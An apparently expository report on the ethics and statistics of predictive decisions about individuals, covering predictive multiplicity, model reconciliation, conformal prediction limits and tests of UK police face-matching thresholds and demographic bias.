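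In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Sarah Moss argues that to convict, jurors must know that the defendant is guilty, which requires them to rule out the relevant alternatives. Jurors in the prison case can't rule out that the defendant is the hundredth prisoner. Jurors who hear a good eyewitness may ignore the mere possibility of a mistake until someone gives them a reason to consider it, such as poor light. For Moss, relevance is partly a moral matter, because when forming a belief about a person, one should often keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. This fits what courts do, though an actuary is likely to say that it restates the intuition in dispute.

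Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both the causal and the sensitivity accounts, and argues that both imply an innocent person can't be convicted without someone being at fault. If the defendant is innocent, guilt can't have caused the evidence, and the evidence is present even though the accusation is false. On both accounts, every wrongful conviction would therefore rest on the wrong kind of evidence, even if the jury had weighed everything perfectly. The more modest claim that evidence should respond to what the defendant did seems to survive.

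### Is a face match more like the rodeo or the eyewitness?

Suppose police search a database of 10 million photographs for the face of a robber on a security video, and the search returns one man's name. The match is like an eyewitness identification under the causal test, because the robber's face produced the image, and if the man is the robber, that explains the match. The match also does well on sensitivity, because if someone else had committed the robbery, the video would have shown another face and the search would probably not have returned this man. Enoch and colleagues suggest that DNA evidence, which courts accept, is sensitive in the same way. By contrast, the evidence against the rodeo spectator would have been the same whatever he did.

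But evidence of the right kind can still be very weak. Thomson describes a witness who sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder. The defendant, Mullins, fits this description, and only one man in 10 million does. But in a world of a billion men, 100 would fit it, so without further evidence the probability that Mullins did it is 1%. The testimony is good evidence that the killer fits the description, but it doesn't distinguish Mullins from the other 99 men who fit it.

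A large database can produce the same result. If the matcher wrongly accepts 1 in 100,000 photographs of other people, a search of 10 million will turn up about 100 innocent matches, and at most one of the matches is the robber. Unless the scores separate them, each has a probability of about 1%. Now suppose that detectives already have a suspect, whom other evidence makes 10% likely to be the robber, and they compare only his photograph with the video. If the same matcher recognizes the right person 90% of the time, a match raises the probability to 99.99%. (This assumes that the other evidence has nothing to do with how he looks. If a witness picked him out for his resemblance to the robber, the match adds much less.)

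Several matches may not be much better evidence than one. Schauer imagines a man facing four separate accusations, each 80% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%, and Schauer asks whether courts are right to acquit him of all four. Police who reasoned this way about a man the matcher linked to four robberies could be wrong, because the matches may not be independent. If one robber committed all four, an innocent man could match every time because he looks like the robber.

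A database match is therefore ordinary identification evidence, but it can be very poor evidence. The main objection to arresting someone on a match alone is that he is probably innocent, and even someone who relies only on statistics can accept that objection. Moss's account adds the useful instruction to rule out a lookalike before making an arrest.

### Adding up harms

People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about whether small benefits to many people can justify a serious harm to a few. Consequentialists add up the benefits and harms. Contractualists ask whether we could justify a principle to each person, and they compare one person's complaint with another's. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once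 would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his.

The result of the comparison depends on when one makes it. Suppose face matching in a city of a million people prevents 1,000 burglaries a year and causes ten wrongful arrests.

- A consequentialist objects only if a wrongful arrest is more than 100 times as bad as a burglary.
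- A contractualist who compares complaints after the fact sets one person in a cell against one person with a burgled house. If the arrest is the worse of the two, the system is unacceptable, even if it prevents a million burglaries.
- A contractualist who compares them in advance gives each resident a 1 in 100,000 risk of wrongful arrest and a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding a burglary. If everyone runs the same risk, this gives the same answer as adding up.

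Comparing complaints after the fact seems to forbid too much. Air travel and vaccines eventually kill someone, and most of the people who benefit gain something less important than a life. Scanlon responds by allowing risky activities if people take reasonable precautions. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for comparing people's prospects in advance. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Choosing the first vaccine because death is the worst complaint would mean refusing a gamble that is in every child's interest.

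But people often don't run equal risks. Suppose that all ten wrongful arrests fall among 1,000 residents whose faces the matcher tends to confuse with others. Each of them has a 1 in 100 risk of wrongful arrest, ten times the chance of avoiding a burglary. If the two harms are about equally bad, each of these residents loses far more than anyone else gains, and they can object in advance. The totals haven't changed, so the consequentialist's answer hasn't either. (It also matters which group one uses to work out a person's risk, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.)

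Frick adds that if a policy has several stages, officials must be able to justify each stage to the people it affects at the time. A lottery to choose subjects for deadly medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects in advance, but that wouldn't justify forcing the loser onto the operating table. In the face-matching example with a 9% predictive value, an innocent passer-by has only a 1% chance of being flagged. But once the camera has flagged someone, the chance that he is innocent is ten in eleven, and the officer has to justify the arrest at this stage. Frick's condition therefore seems to make the predictive value the relevant figure for an arrest. The condition still allows some errors, since a court can tell a defendant that it was almost certain of his guilt.

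The suspect's complaint may not be the strongest. If the matches help police catch a murderer before the next killing, the person who would have been killed has a far stronger complaint than a suspect who spends a night in a cell. In triage, the patients who risk having an emergency missed also gain from faster treatment of real emergencies, so contractualists and consequentialists will often agree.

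### Should anyone predict what a person will do?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan object to the general practice of training models to predict people's futures and making decisions about them on that basis. They examine eight systems, including ones for pretrial release and lending, and describe seven recurring flaws. For example, nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning. Developers train models on outcomes they can measure, such as arrests, instead of the ones that matter, such as crime. A judge with a good prediction of who will miss a court date still doesn't know whether jail or a reminder would work better. And if an organization gives people a proper way to contest its decisions, it loses much of the efficiency that made the model attractive. Wang and colleagues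 conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

Grove and Meehl give the best answer, which is that one can't choose an action without predicting its effects. A judge who reads a file and grants bail is predicting that the defendant will come back, and doing nothing is also a choice. If the judge predicts worse than a formula, banning the formula makes the decisions worse. This reply is strong in lending, where a bank has to estimate somehow who will repay. It is weaker where the prediction creates the intervention. Police who draw up a list of likely future offenders could do without one, and a city that uses a model to ration help for tenants might be able to help them all.

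The objection also doesn't apply equally to the three main examples. A face match concerns something that has already happened, and a patient with chest pain either is or isn't having a heart attack, so someone can check both. A man whom the police wrongly match can produce an alibi, and a hospital can order a blood test. A loan applicant can correct a mistake in his file, but he can't prove that he will repay, and if the bank refuses him, nobody will find out whether he would have.

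### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a different protection in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022). Every data-driven rule has exceptions, and adding one data point to the training set can completely change the rule and who its exceptions are. They therefore argue that when the risk of harm is high, a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person. Respecting the right means considering how individualized the decision is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. The right doesn't require the person to prove that the rule made a mistake, nor does it forbid data-driven rules.

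An obvious objection to relying on a formula is that it can miss a decisive fact about an individual. Grove and Meehl discuss a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. If the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, anyone should override the formula. Most exceptions are less clear. If a parole board overrides a formula for 100 prisoners and is right about 40 of them, it corrects 40 errors and introduces 60. Since people rarely predict better than formulas overall, Grove and Meehl conclude that people's overrides tend to be wrong. They concede that some justified overrides may be hidden among many that reflect only inconsistent judgment, and that they knew of no study that had separated the two.

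But their arithmetic counts both errors equally. Suppose the formula would have kept all 100 prisoners in, and the board released them. Then 40 harmless people went free, along with 60 who reoffended. If needless imprisonment is ten times as bad as a new offence, the overrides prevented 400 units of harm and caused 60. An actuary would reply that the formula should have had a stricter threshold. If the formula were well calibrated and had a threshold of 10/11, the board could improve on it only by using information the formula lacked to pick out prisoners of whom more than one in eleven were harmless.

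That reply accepts the formula's probabilities without question, which Cen and Raghavan warn against. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) offers a way to contest them. Someone who distrusts a model proposes a rival. If the two disagree substantially about a large share of people, one can use the disagreement to find a large group for which they predict different average outcomes. One can then use data on that group to show that at least one model is wrong, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. Repeating this brings the models into near agreement about almost everyone, although they may agree and still be wrong. An expert body with enough data could do this, but a refused borrower could not do it alone.

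Roth and colleagues also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. They can't say what Kasey's true probability is, so they suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to Kasey. This would be a practical way to honour the right to be an exception, because so few people would qualify. But it would miss anyone about whom both models were wrong in the same way. People like Kasey are also guaranteed to be rare only if the models have been through the procedure, so a bank or hospital that trains its model in the usual way can't count on having few such cases.

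## Refitting studies: how far equally accurate models disagree about one person

To find out how many people are in Kasey's position, researchers train many models for the same task, varying choices that a competent developer could have made differently, and compare the models' predictions for each person. They call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Studies have found it in about 1% to 50% of cases, depending on the task and on how strictly researchers define disagreement.

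### Why one person can have several risks

A model's risk estimate for a person is an estimate of the share of people with the same recorded characteristics who have the outcome. Those people are the person's reference class, and everyone belongs to many possible reference classes. Stern (2010) recounts in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that the logician John Venn pointed this out in 1866. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that Alice, who is 65 and has high blood pressure, will die within a year. Roth and colleagues note that it could count deaths among women of her age with high blood pressure, or also take account of her weight, job, marital status or vaccinations. Each choice will generally give a different figure. The insurer can't use everything it knows about Alice, because hardly anyone would match her.

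Several of these figures can be correct at once. Suppose 10% of women with a tumour the same size as one patient's have cancer, and 40% of women with her blood test result do. A model that used only tumour size would give her a risk of 10%, a model that used only the blood test would give her 40%, and both could be perfectly calibrated.

Stern shows that this can happen even when the models are equally good by the usual measures. In Stern's example, three of six patients will have a medical event. A model divides them into a high-risk group, in which two of three have the event, and a low-risk group, in which one of three does. There are nine ways to do this, all with identical calibration and discrimination. Each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in six of the nine and in the low-risk group in the other three.

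Stern concludes that models sort a population by risk but don't pinpoint any one person's risk. That seems right, but some estimates can still be better than others. A doctor has a reason to prefer a model that predicts better on new patients, so the difficulty comes when two models predict equally well.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish two reasons for being unsure about a person's outcome. One is chance: even with the best possible model, two patients with the same characteristics may have different outcomes. The other is ignorance of what the best possible model is. Barreñada and colleagues divide this ignorance into three parts:

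- Estimation uncertainty arises because a different sample of training patients would have produced a somewhat different model.
- Model uncertainty arises because developers could have chosen another type of model or other predictors.
- Applicability uncertainty arises because hospitals measure things differently and treat different populations.

More training data reliably reduces only estimation uncertainty, which is also the only part that an ordinary confidence interval covers.

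What counts as chance depends on what we have measured. An ovarian tumour is already benign or malignant when the surgeon looks at the scan, so the "chance" in a cancer model's estimate comes from information its predictors leave out, and another test might remove it. Some chance would remain in a credit score whatever we measured, because repayment may depend on a job loss that hasn't happened yet.

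Outcome data can't show how much of a risk is due to chance. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided at random, at the start of time, which days would be wet. The weather records would look the same in both. A refitting study can therefore measure only how far reasonable models are from one another, not how far a model is from someone's true probability, if there is such a thing.

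### From intensive care to ovarian cancer

Stern's main evidence is a 1995 study by Lemeshow and colleagues. They applied two models that predict death in intensive care to 11,320 patients. The models had similar discrimination and calibration, and the average difference between their predictions was only one percentage point, because the differences in each direction cancelled out. But the predictions differed by 10 to 20 points for 19.1% of patients and by more than 20 points for another 19.8%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common. Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use such models to compare intensive care units or plan trials, but not to decide on the care of individual patients.

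Those models disagreed at least partly because their designers had chosen different risk factors. Barreñada and colleagues kept the same six candidate predictors throughout, including the woman's age, the size of the tumour and a blood marker, to see how much disagreement remained. They set aside 100 women who had had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium, and trained models to estimate each woman's risk of cancer. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining the measurements and handling missing ones, and training patients from 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, which made 594 scenarios. They drew 100 random training samples for each scenario, giving 59,400 models, and repeated this for three sizes of training sample.

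The table shows the results for the smallest and largest samples. The 95% range is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of the models' estimates for one woman. The last column counts the models whose estimates fell on the opposite side of a 10% threshold for surgery from most of the others.

| What varied | Training patients | Mean AUC | Average 95% range for one woman | Models that disagreed with the majority decision |
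|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Training sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

A developer who trained one type of model on 10,000 patients from one hospital would see something like the second row and conclude that the estimates were stable. Once the other choices vary as well, the average range is almost ten times as wide, and for one woman the estimates covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. If two hospitals each picked one of these models at random, they would reach different decisions about somewhere between 11% and 20% of the women. (If a share *m* of models dissent on a woman, two random models disagree about her with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*).)

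Some of these disagreements matter more than others. A 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm for a woman whose risk is 12% is 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 without surgery and 0.88 with it, so the wrong choice adds only 0.2. At a risk of 40%, it adds 3. With ranges as wide as these, in some of the disagreements the wrong choice is likely to do much more harm than it would near the threshold.

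The study somewhat overstates how far *equally accurate* models disagree. Although the mean AUC hardly changed, the AUCs of individual models trained on 10,000 patients ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. By the study's measure of clinical usefulness, some models were worse than no model. A careful hospital would have rejected those, and the remaining models would presumably agree more. But 100 test patients are too few to tell good models from lucky ones, and models using different predictors would have disagreed more. The large training samples were synthetic, generated to resemble real patients.

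Barreñada and colleagues find much the same problem as Lemeshow and colleagues but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They think that benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model. They add that doctors should discuss the uncertainty with patients, that a model should inform the decision but not determine it, and that the model's estimate could be withheld when it would be based on too few similar patients. This seems the better conclusion for medicine, where the alternative is a doctor's unaided judgement, which is rarely more accurate than a formula. But it relies on a conversation between doctor and patient, and suspects and loan applicants usually get no such conversation, even when a score has put an applicant in the wrong risk band.

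### Random seeds and prison records

Predictions can vary even when a developer has settled all these choices, because training a neural network usually begins from random numbers. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks to classify five kinds of medical image, in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The 50 networks of one type disagreed on 1.2% of blood cell images, while the 50 of another type disagreed on 50% of breast ultrasounds.

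One differing prediction among 50 is enough to count as disagreement here, and the breast ultrasound set was very small, with 546 training images and 156 test images. The networks were "equally valid" in the sense that comparing their error rates couldn't tell them apart, but with only 156 test images, that comparison couldn't distinguish a 7% error rate from a 14% one. Comparing the networks image by image revealed more differences. For one type of network reading CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Some of the apparent arbitrariness therefore comes from testing on too few cases, and a larger test would have given the hospital a reason to choose one network over another.

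Lockfisch and colleagues found that larger networks agreed with each other more where they were also more accurate. The team also ran up to ten networks together, giving an answer only when all of them agreed and leaving the other cases to a doctor. This generally made the answers more accurate and more stable, but fewer cases got an answer. It did not help with images that every network got wrong, which were a particular problem with chest X-rays.

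Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement than theory allows. Catalan prisons have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison for a new crime. Singh and Castillo trained 78 alternative models of similar accuracy on past releases and tested them on the 1,881 inmates released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about an inmate 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of inmates. (Both figures describe the same models. Anyone who reports only the 91% leaves out that about three inmates in ten could have had a different result.)

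Models disagree most when their errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. Suppose every model is wrong about 35% of inmates, roughly the error rate of similar models in the study. In the worst case, each inmate is misclassified by a different 35% of the models, and two random models disagree about him with probability 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46%. The actual models disagreed far less because they mostly made the same mistakes, so their agreement makes a decision less arbitrary but not more accurate.

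The agreement may also be partly due to how Singh and Castillo chose their models. All 78 were simple scoring systems from the same family. None could raise an inmate's score for making progress in rehabilitation, and all had similar error rates across groups. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that an equally good model they didn't find might reverse a given inmate's prediction.

They then tested a policy of giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models assigned him, which is close to what Roth and colleagues had suggested for Kasey. Compared with a single model from the same family, this cut the share of inmates who did not reoffend but were wrongly marked as likely to from 43% to 28%, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 inmates, that is about 200 fewer people wrongly marked and 77 more reoffenders missed. The policy is an improvement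 if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly marking someone.

Plain accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, mainly because most inmates don't reoffend, so a policy that marks fewer of them is right more often. Balanced accuracy, which gives reoffenders and others equal weight, hardly changed (70.0% to 70.6%). A stricter threshold might have done about as well. The better argument for the policy is that inmates can't see the scoring rule, so they can't point out that an equally good one would have favoured them. Singh and Castillo recommend the policy for punitive decisions. It would be dangerous in triage, because nurses send home the patients with the lowest scores.

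Even a single finished model can give different answers on different computers. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a small language model on about 204,000 records, such as loan applications and hospital stays. A common setting that rounds numbers more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one type of chip and 39 on another. Of the people affected on either chip, only about 38% were affected on both. This effect is tiny, but compressing a model to run it more cheaply can have a much larger one. In one task, a compressed version of a larger model selected 54% of people instead of 45%.

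### Reconciling two models

To illustrate the procedure of Roth and colleagues, suppose a hospital has an old and a new triage model, and the records of 10,000 patients that were not used to build either model.

1. The hospital finds the patients on whom the models differ by more than some margin, say 20 points, and separates those for whom the old model gives the higher risk from those for whom the new one does.
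2. Suppose the old model gives the higher risk for 1,000 patients, with an average of 40% against the new model's 10%. The hospital counts how many of the 1,000 had an emergency. If 150 did, the true average is 15%, and the old model is 25 points too high.
3. The hospital subtracts 25 points from the old model's estimate for everyone in this group. The model's mean squared error falls by the group's share of patients times the square of the correction, 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006.
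4. The hospital repeats these steps until the models differ by more than 20 points for only a small share of patients.

The procedure works because two averages more than 20 points apart can't both be within 10 points of the truth. Each correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. So if two equally accurate models disagree widely about many people, the hospital can build a more accurate one.

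Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the reconciliation procedure 4,517 times on five public datasets, including ones on reoffending and credit. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was in the hundreds, and in nearly all cases no disagreements of more than 20 points remained.

The procedure requires both sides to accept the same data, so it does not necessarily contradict Barreñada and colleagues, who regard such disagreement as partly unavoidable. Much of the disagreement over the 100 women came from training on patients in different hospitals or measuring tumours in different ways. Leuven could reconcile its models using its own records, but it would first have to decide which measurements to trust and whether past patients resemble the next one.

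The procedure also gives little assurance about any one patient. Suppose the old model put a woman's risk at 40% and the correction lowers it to 15%. That is below the 17% threshold for referral in the earlier triage example, so the nurse sends her home. The correction was right on average for the 1,000 patients in her group, but she may be one of the 150 who had an emergency. With more than two models, the result also depends on the order in which they are reconciled. Behzad and colleagues got a final squared error of 0.146 with one order and 0.155 with another on the same income data. Someone's prediction may therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice, even though the models now agree.

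The models will also still disagree about some people. To shrink that group from 5% of patients to 1%, a fivefold reduction, Roth and colleagues need about 125 times as many records, because the number needed grows roughly with the cube of the reduction.

### When a coverage guarantee holds only on average

Another approach is to attach a margin of error to each prediction. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do this because it works with any model and guarantees how often, on average, the resulting range will contain the true result. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The developer tests it on 99 patients who were not in the training data, ranks the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 6 points. Each new patient then gets the model's prediction plus or minus 6. If a new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her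 error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It will therefore be among the 90 smallest, and so within the range, at least 90% of the time.

But that 90% is an average over all patients. If the ranges contain the true result for 95% of people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients, and for only 45% of the rest, the average is still 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*) point out that a doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

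Milder versions of this occur in practice. In a test on images of skin lesions, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a method met its target overall but fell short of it for melanoma, the most dangerous diagnosis, and exceeded it for ordinary moles. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease will progress. Ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so for only 83% of visits by the most severely impaired patients. That figure comes from 40 visits, so the shortfall could easily be chance. But across the groups at high clinical risk, coverage fell short by an average of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 9.

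The obvious solution is to demand 90% coverage for every individual. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that rules this out. Write *C*(*x*) for the range given to a person with characteristics *x*, and *Y* for the true result. Suppose a method guarantees that

P(*Y* is in *C*(*x*) | the person has characteristics *x*) ≥ 90%

for almost every *x*, whatever the population is like. Then the expected width of *C*(*x*) is infinite for almost every *x*, except for combinations of characteristics that a definite share of the population has in common. If no one in the data is exactly like this patient, the data can't rule out that people exactly like her respond to the drug in a completely different way. Only a range that allows for anything is safe. The exception doesn't help much, since a guarantee for everyone with the same age and sex is a guarantee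 for a group.

Guaranteeing coverage for groups instead of individuals is difficult too. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every possible group that contains at least a tenth of patients. One way is to make the ranges so wide that they fail for only 0.5% of patients overall. Even if all the failures fell in a single tenth of the population, only 5% of that group would be affected. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better.

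Developers can do better by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes and using data from patients like the one in question, though nobody can fully check that assumption for an unusual patient. They can also name the groups that matter in advance and calibrate each one separately, provided each has enough people. With only four past patients, even a range as wide as their largest error covers the next patient just 80% of the time, and guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19 past patients. Zhong and colleagues pooled data to get around such shortages and brought coverage for the most severely impaired patients back up to 90%, but the ranges had to be about twice as wide. Developers can go further by calibrating around each individual patient, but *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that this often made the predictions much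 vaguer, and that the results varied more with the random seed and with how the researchers split the data.

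## Controlled tests of police face matching and chatbot triage

A refitting study can show that two models disagree about someone, but not which one is wrong. To count errors, testers need cases whose right answers they already know. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published such tests of two systems already in use, the face search that British police forces share and a chatbot that gives the public medical advice. In both, the number of errors depended heavily on a threshold that the people affected couldn't see.

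### Searching millions of faces

A detective has a still from a security camera and wants to know who it shows. Software compares the face with every photograph in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs, up to some maximum number, and can leave out any that score below a threshold. This is a one-to-many search. (A phone that unlocks for its owner makes only one comparison.)

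A search for the man in the still may miss him even if he is in the database, and any photographs it returns will be of other people if he isn't. The number of these false matches grows with the size of the database. The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A matcher that wrongly accepts one in a million comparisons between different people would therefore return an average of 19 false matches per search. To average one false match in ten searches, it could wrongly accept only about one comparison in 190 million.

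An error rate for a face search therefore means little without the database size and the threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of this software, reports error rates as functions of both. NIST (2021) also distinguishes "investigation", which uses no threshold and has a person review the candidates, from "identification", which uses a threshold above zero.

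The best systems make very few errors in these tests. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes NEC software that missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where 0.1% of searches for people not in the database returned a match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its own software came first in most scenarios in the latest results, from August 2026, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people. In a scenario based on visa and border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry.

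These rates depend on good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautions that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Photographs of a robbery in progress are rarely taken under these conditions.

### The test of the British police database

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, commissioned a test of Cognitec's software for searching the national database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) gives the results. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and made a test database by mixing some of these photographs with about 180,000 real custody photographs. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

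With no threshold, the right photograph ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were present. But a search with no threshold always returns matches, so every search for an absent person returns only photographs of other people. The table shows the results at higher thresholds.

| Threshold | People present who were found | Searches for absent people that returned a stranger | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
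|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The laboratory measured the most widely quoted false positive rates (0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women) at a threshold of 0.8. It chose that threshold to compare groups because the differences between them were visible there.

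According to the Home Office summary, the search finds the right person over 99% of the time "at the operational setting used by police" if that person is in the database. The summary doesn't name the setting, but in the table the search found 99% or more of the people present only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. At those thresholds it also returned strangers, much more often for some groups than for others. The summary describes this bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but if the 99% figure is right, those circumstances seem to include the police's normal setting.

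Some of the group figures are rough. The 9.9% comes from searches for 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The 0.04% for white people has a standard error as large as the figure itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for it. The difference between the groups is far too large to be chance, but the exact ratio between them is very uncertain.

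A false match harms the stranger whose photograph the search returns, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the unidentified person in the still. The laboratory calculated the demographic mix of these strangers, assuming that the people police search for are demographically similar to the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up about 1% of the searches but 9% of the top false candidates. For Asian men the figures were 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%.

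The test database held equal numbers of photographs from each group, though, and the real one surely doesn't. If the real database has the same mix as recent arrests, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test database did, but over 400 times as many of white men. The system would then falsely match white men much more often than it did in the test, and the gap between groups would probably be narrower.

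The false positive rate should also be higher for everyone in the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the test's 180,000 photographs, so a threshold that looks safe in the test can be unsafe in use. If the real database's photographs were like those in the test, a search for an absent person at a threshold of 0.8 would return about three strangers on average (2.7% × 19 million / 180,000). At 0.85, it would return about one stranger in every five searches.

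### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office reports roughly 25,000 searches a month, so the number returning a possible match would fall from about 14,000 to 3,500.

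The police had a reasonable argument for the lower threshold. A search result is supposed to be a lead, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at it and seek other evidence before anyone acts. If checking a stranger's photograph takes a few minutes and missing a rapist does far more harm, then by the threshold formula officers should check many strangers' photographs. This is similar to the nurse ordering a cheap blood test before deciding on a referral. The council's documents recorded that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of this database.

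Critics replied that the public shouldn't have to rely on those checks. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias, and said that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". False matches also waste police time, and Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after one. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed to have been told of the bias only in late 2025.

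The dispute is partly about how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. If police images behaved like the test images and the higher threshold was 0.9, the search would have found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and returned no strangers. For 14% of searches to return someone, the right person must then have been in the database in about 15% of searches. Before the change, 56% of searches returned someone, so nearly three-quarters of those would have returned only strangers. On these assumptions, the higher threshold mostly removed false leads.

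But police images are often much worse than the test images. A blurred picture of the right man may score below 0.9, so the forces may also have lost many good leads. They could have checked by following up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold would have removed, or tried a threshold in between. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false matches and lost the correct match for only 1.6% of the people present.

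The police argument also assumes that officers check the results. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know a search result was a lead rather than evidence, and some acted without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors found excessive reliance on matches in only a small number of cases, but a low threshold is much harder to defend if nobody can be sure that officers will check the results. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports from the same inspection that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is even higher than the 56% before the threshold went up, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same searches.

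### What a better matcher changes

The Cognitec software almost always ranked the right person first when he was in the database. It still needed such a difficult compromise because a stranger in one search can score higher than the right person in another. An investigator who doesn't know whether the suspect is in the database can't tell whether the top match is the suspect or a stranger. Scores for strangers also ran higher among Black women than among white women, so a single threshold treated the two groups differently.

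Another matcher did much better on the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the software that the Home Office had chosen for a new national service. The right person never scored below 3,981, and no stranger scored above 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned no strangers, in every demographic group. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 2% of searches for people not in the database returned a stranger, the rate was 1.5% for white people and 2.4% for Black people, a difference that could be due to chance.

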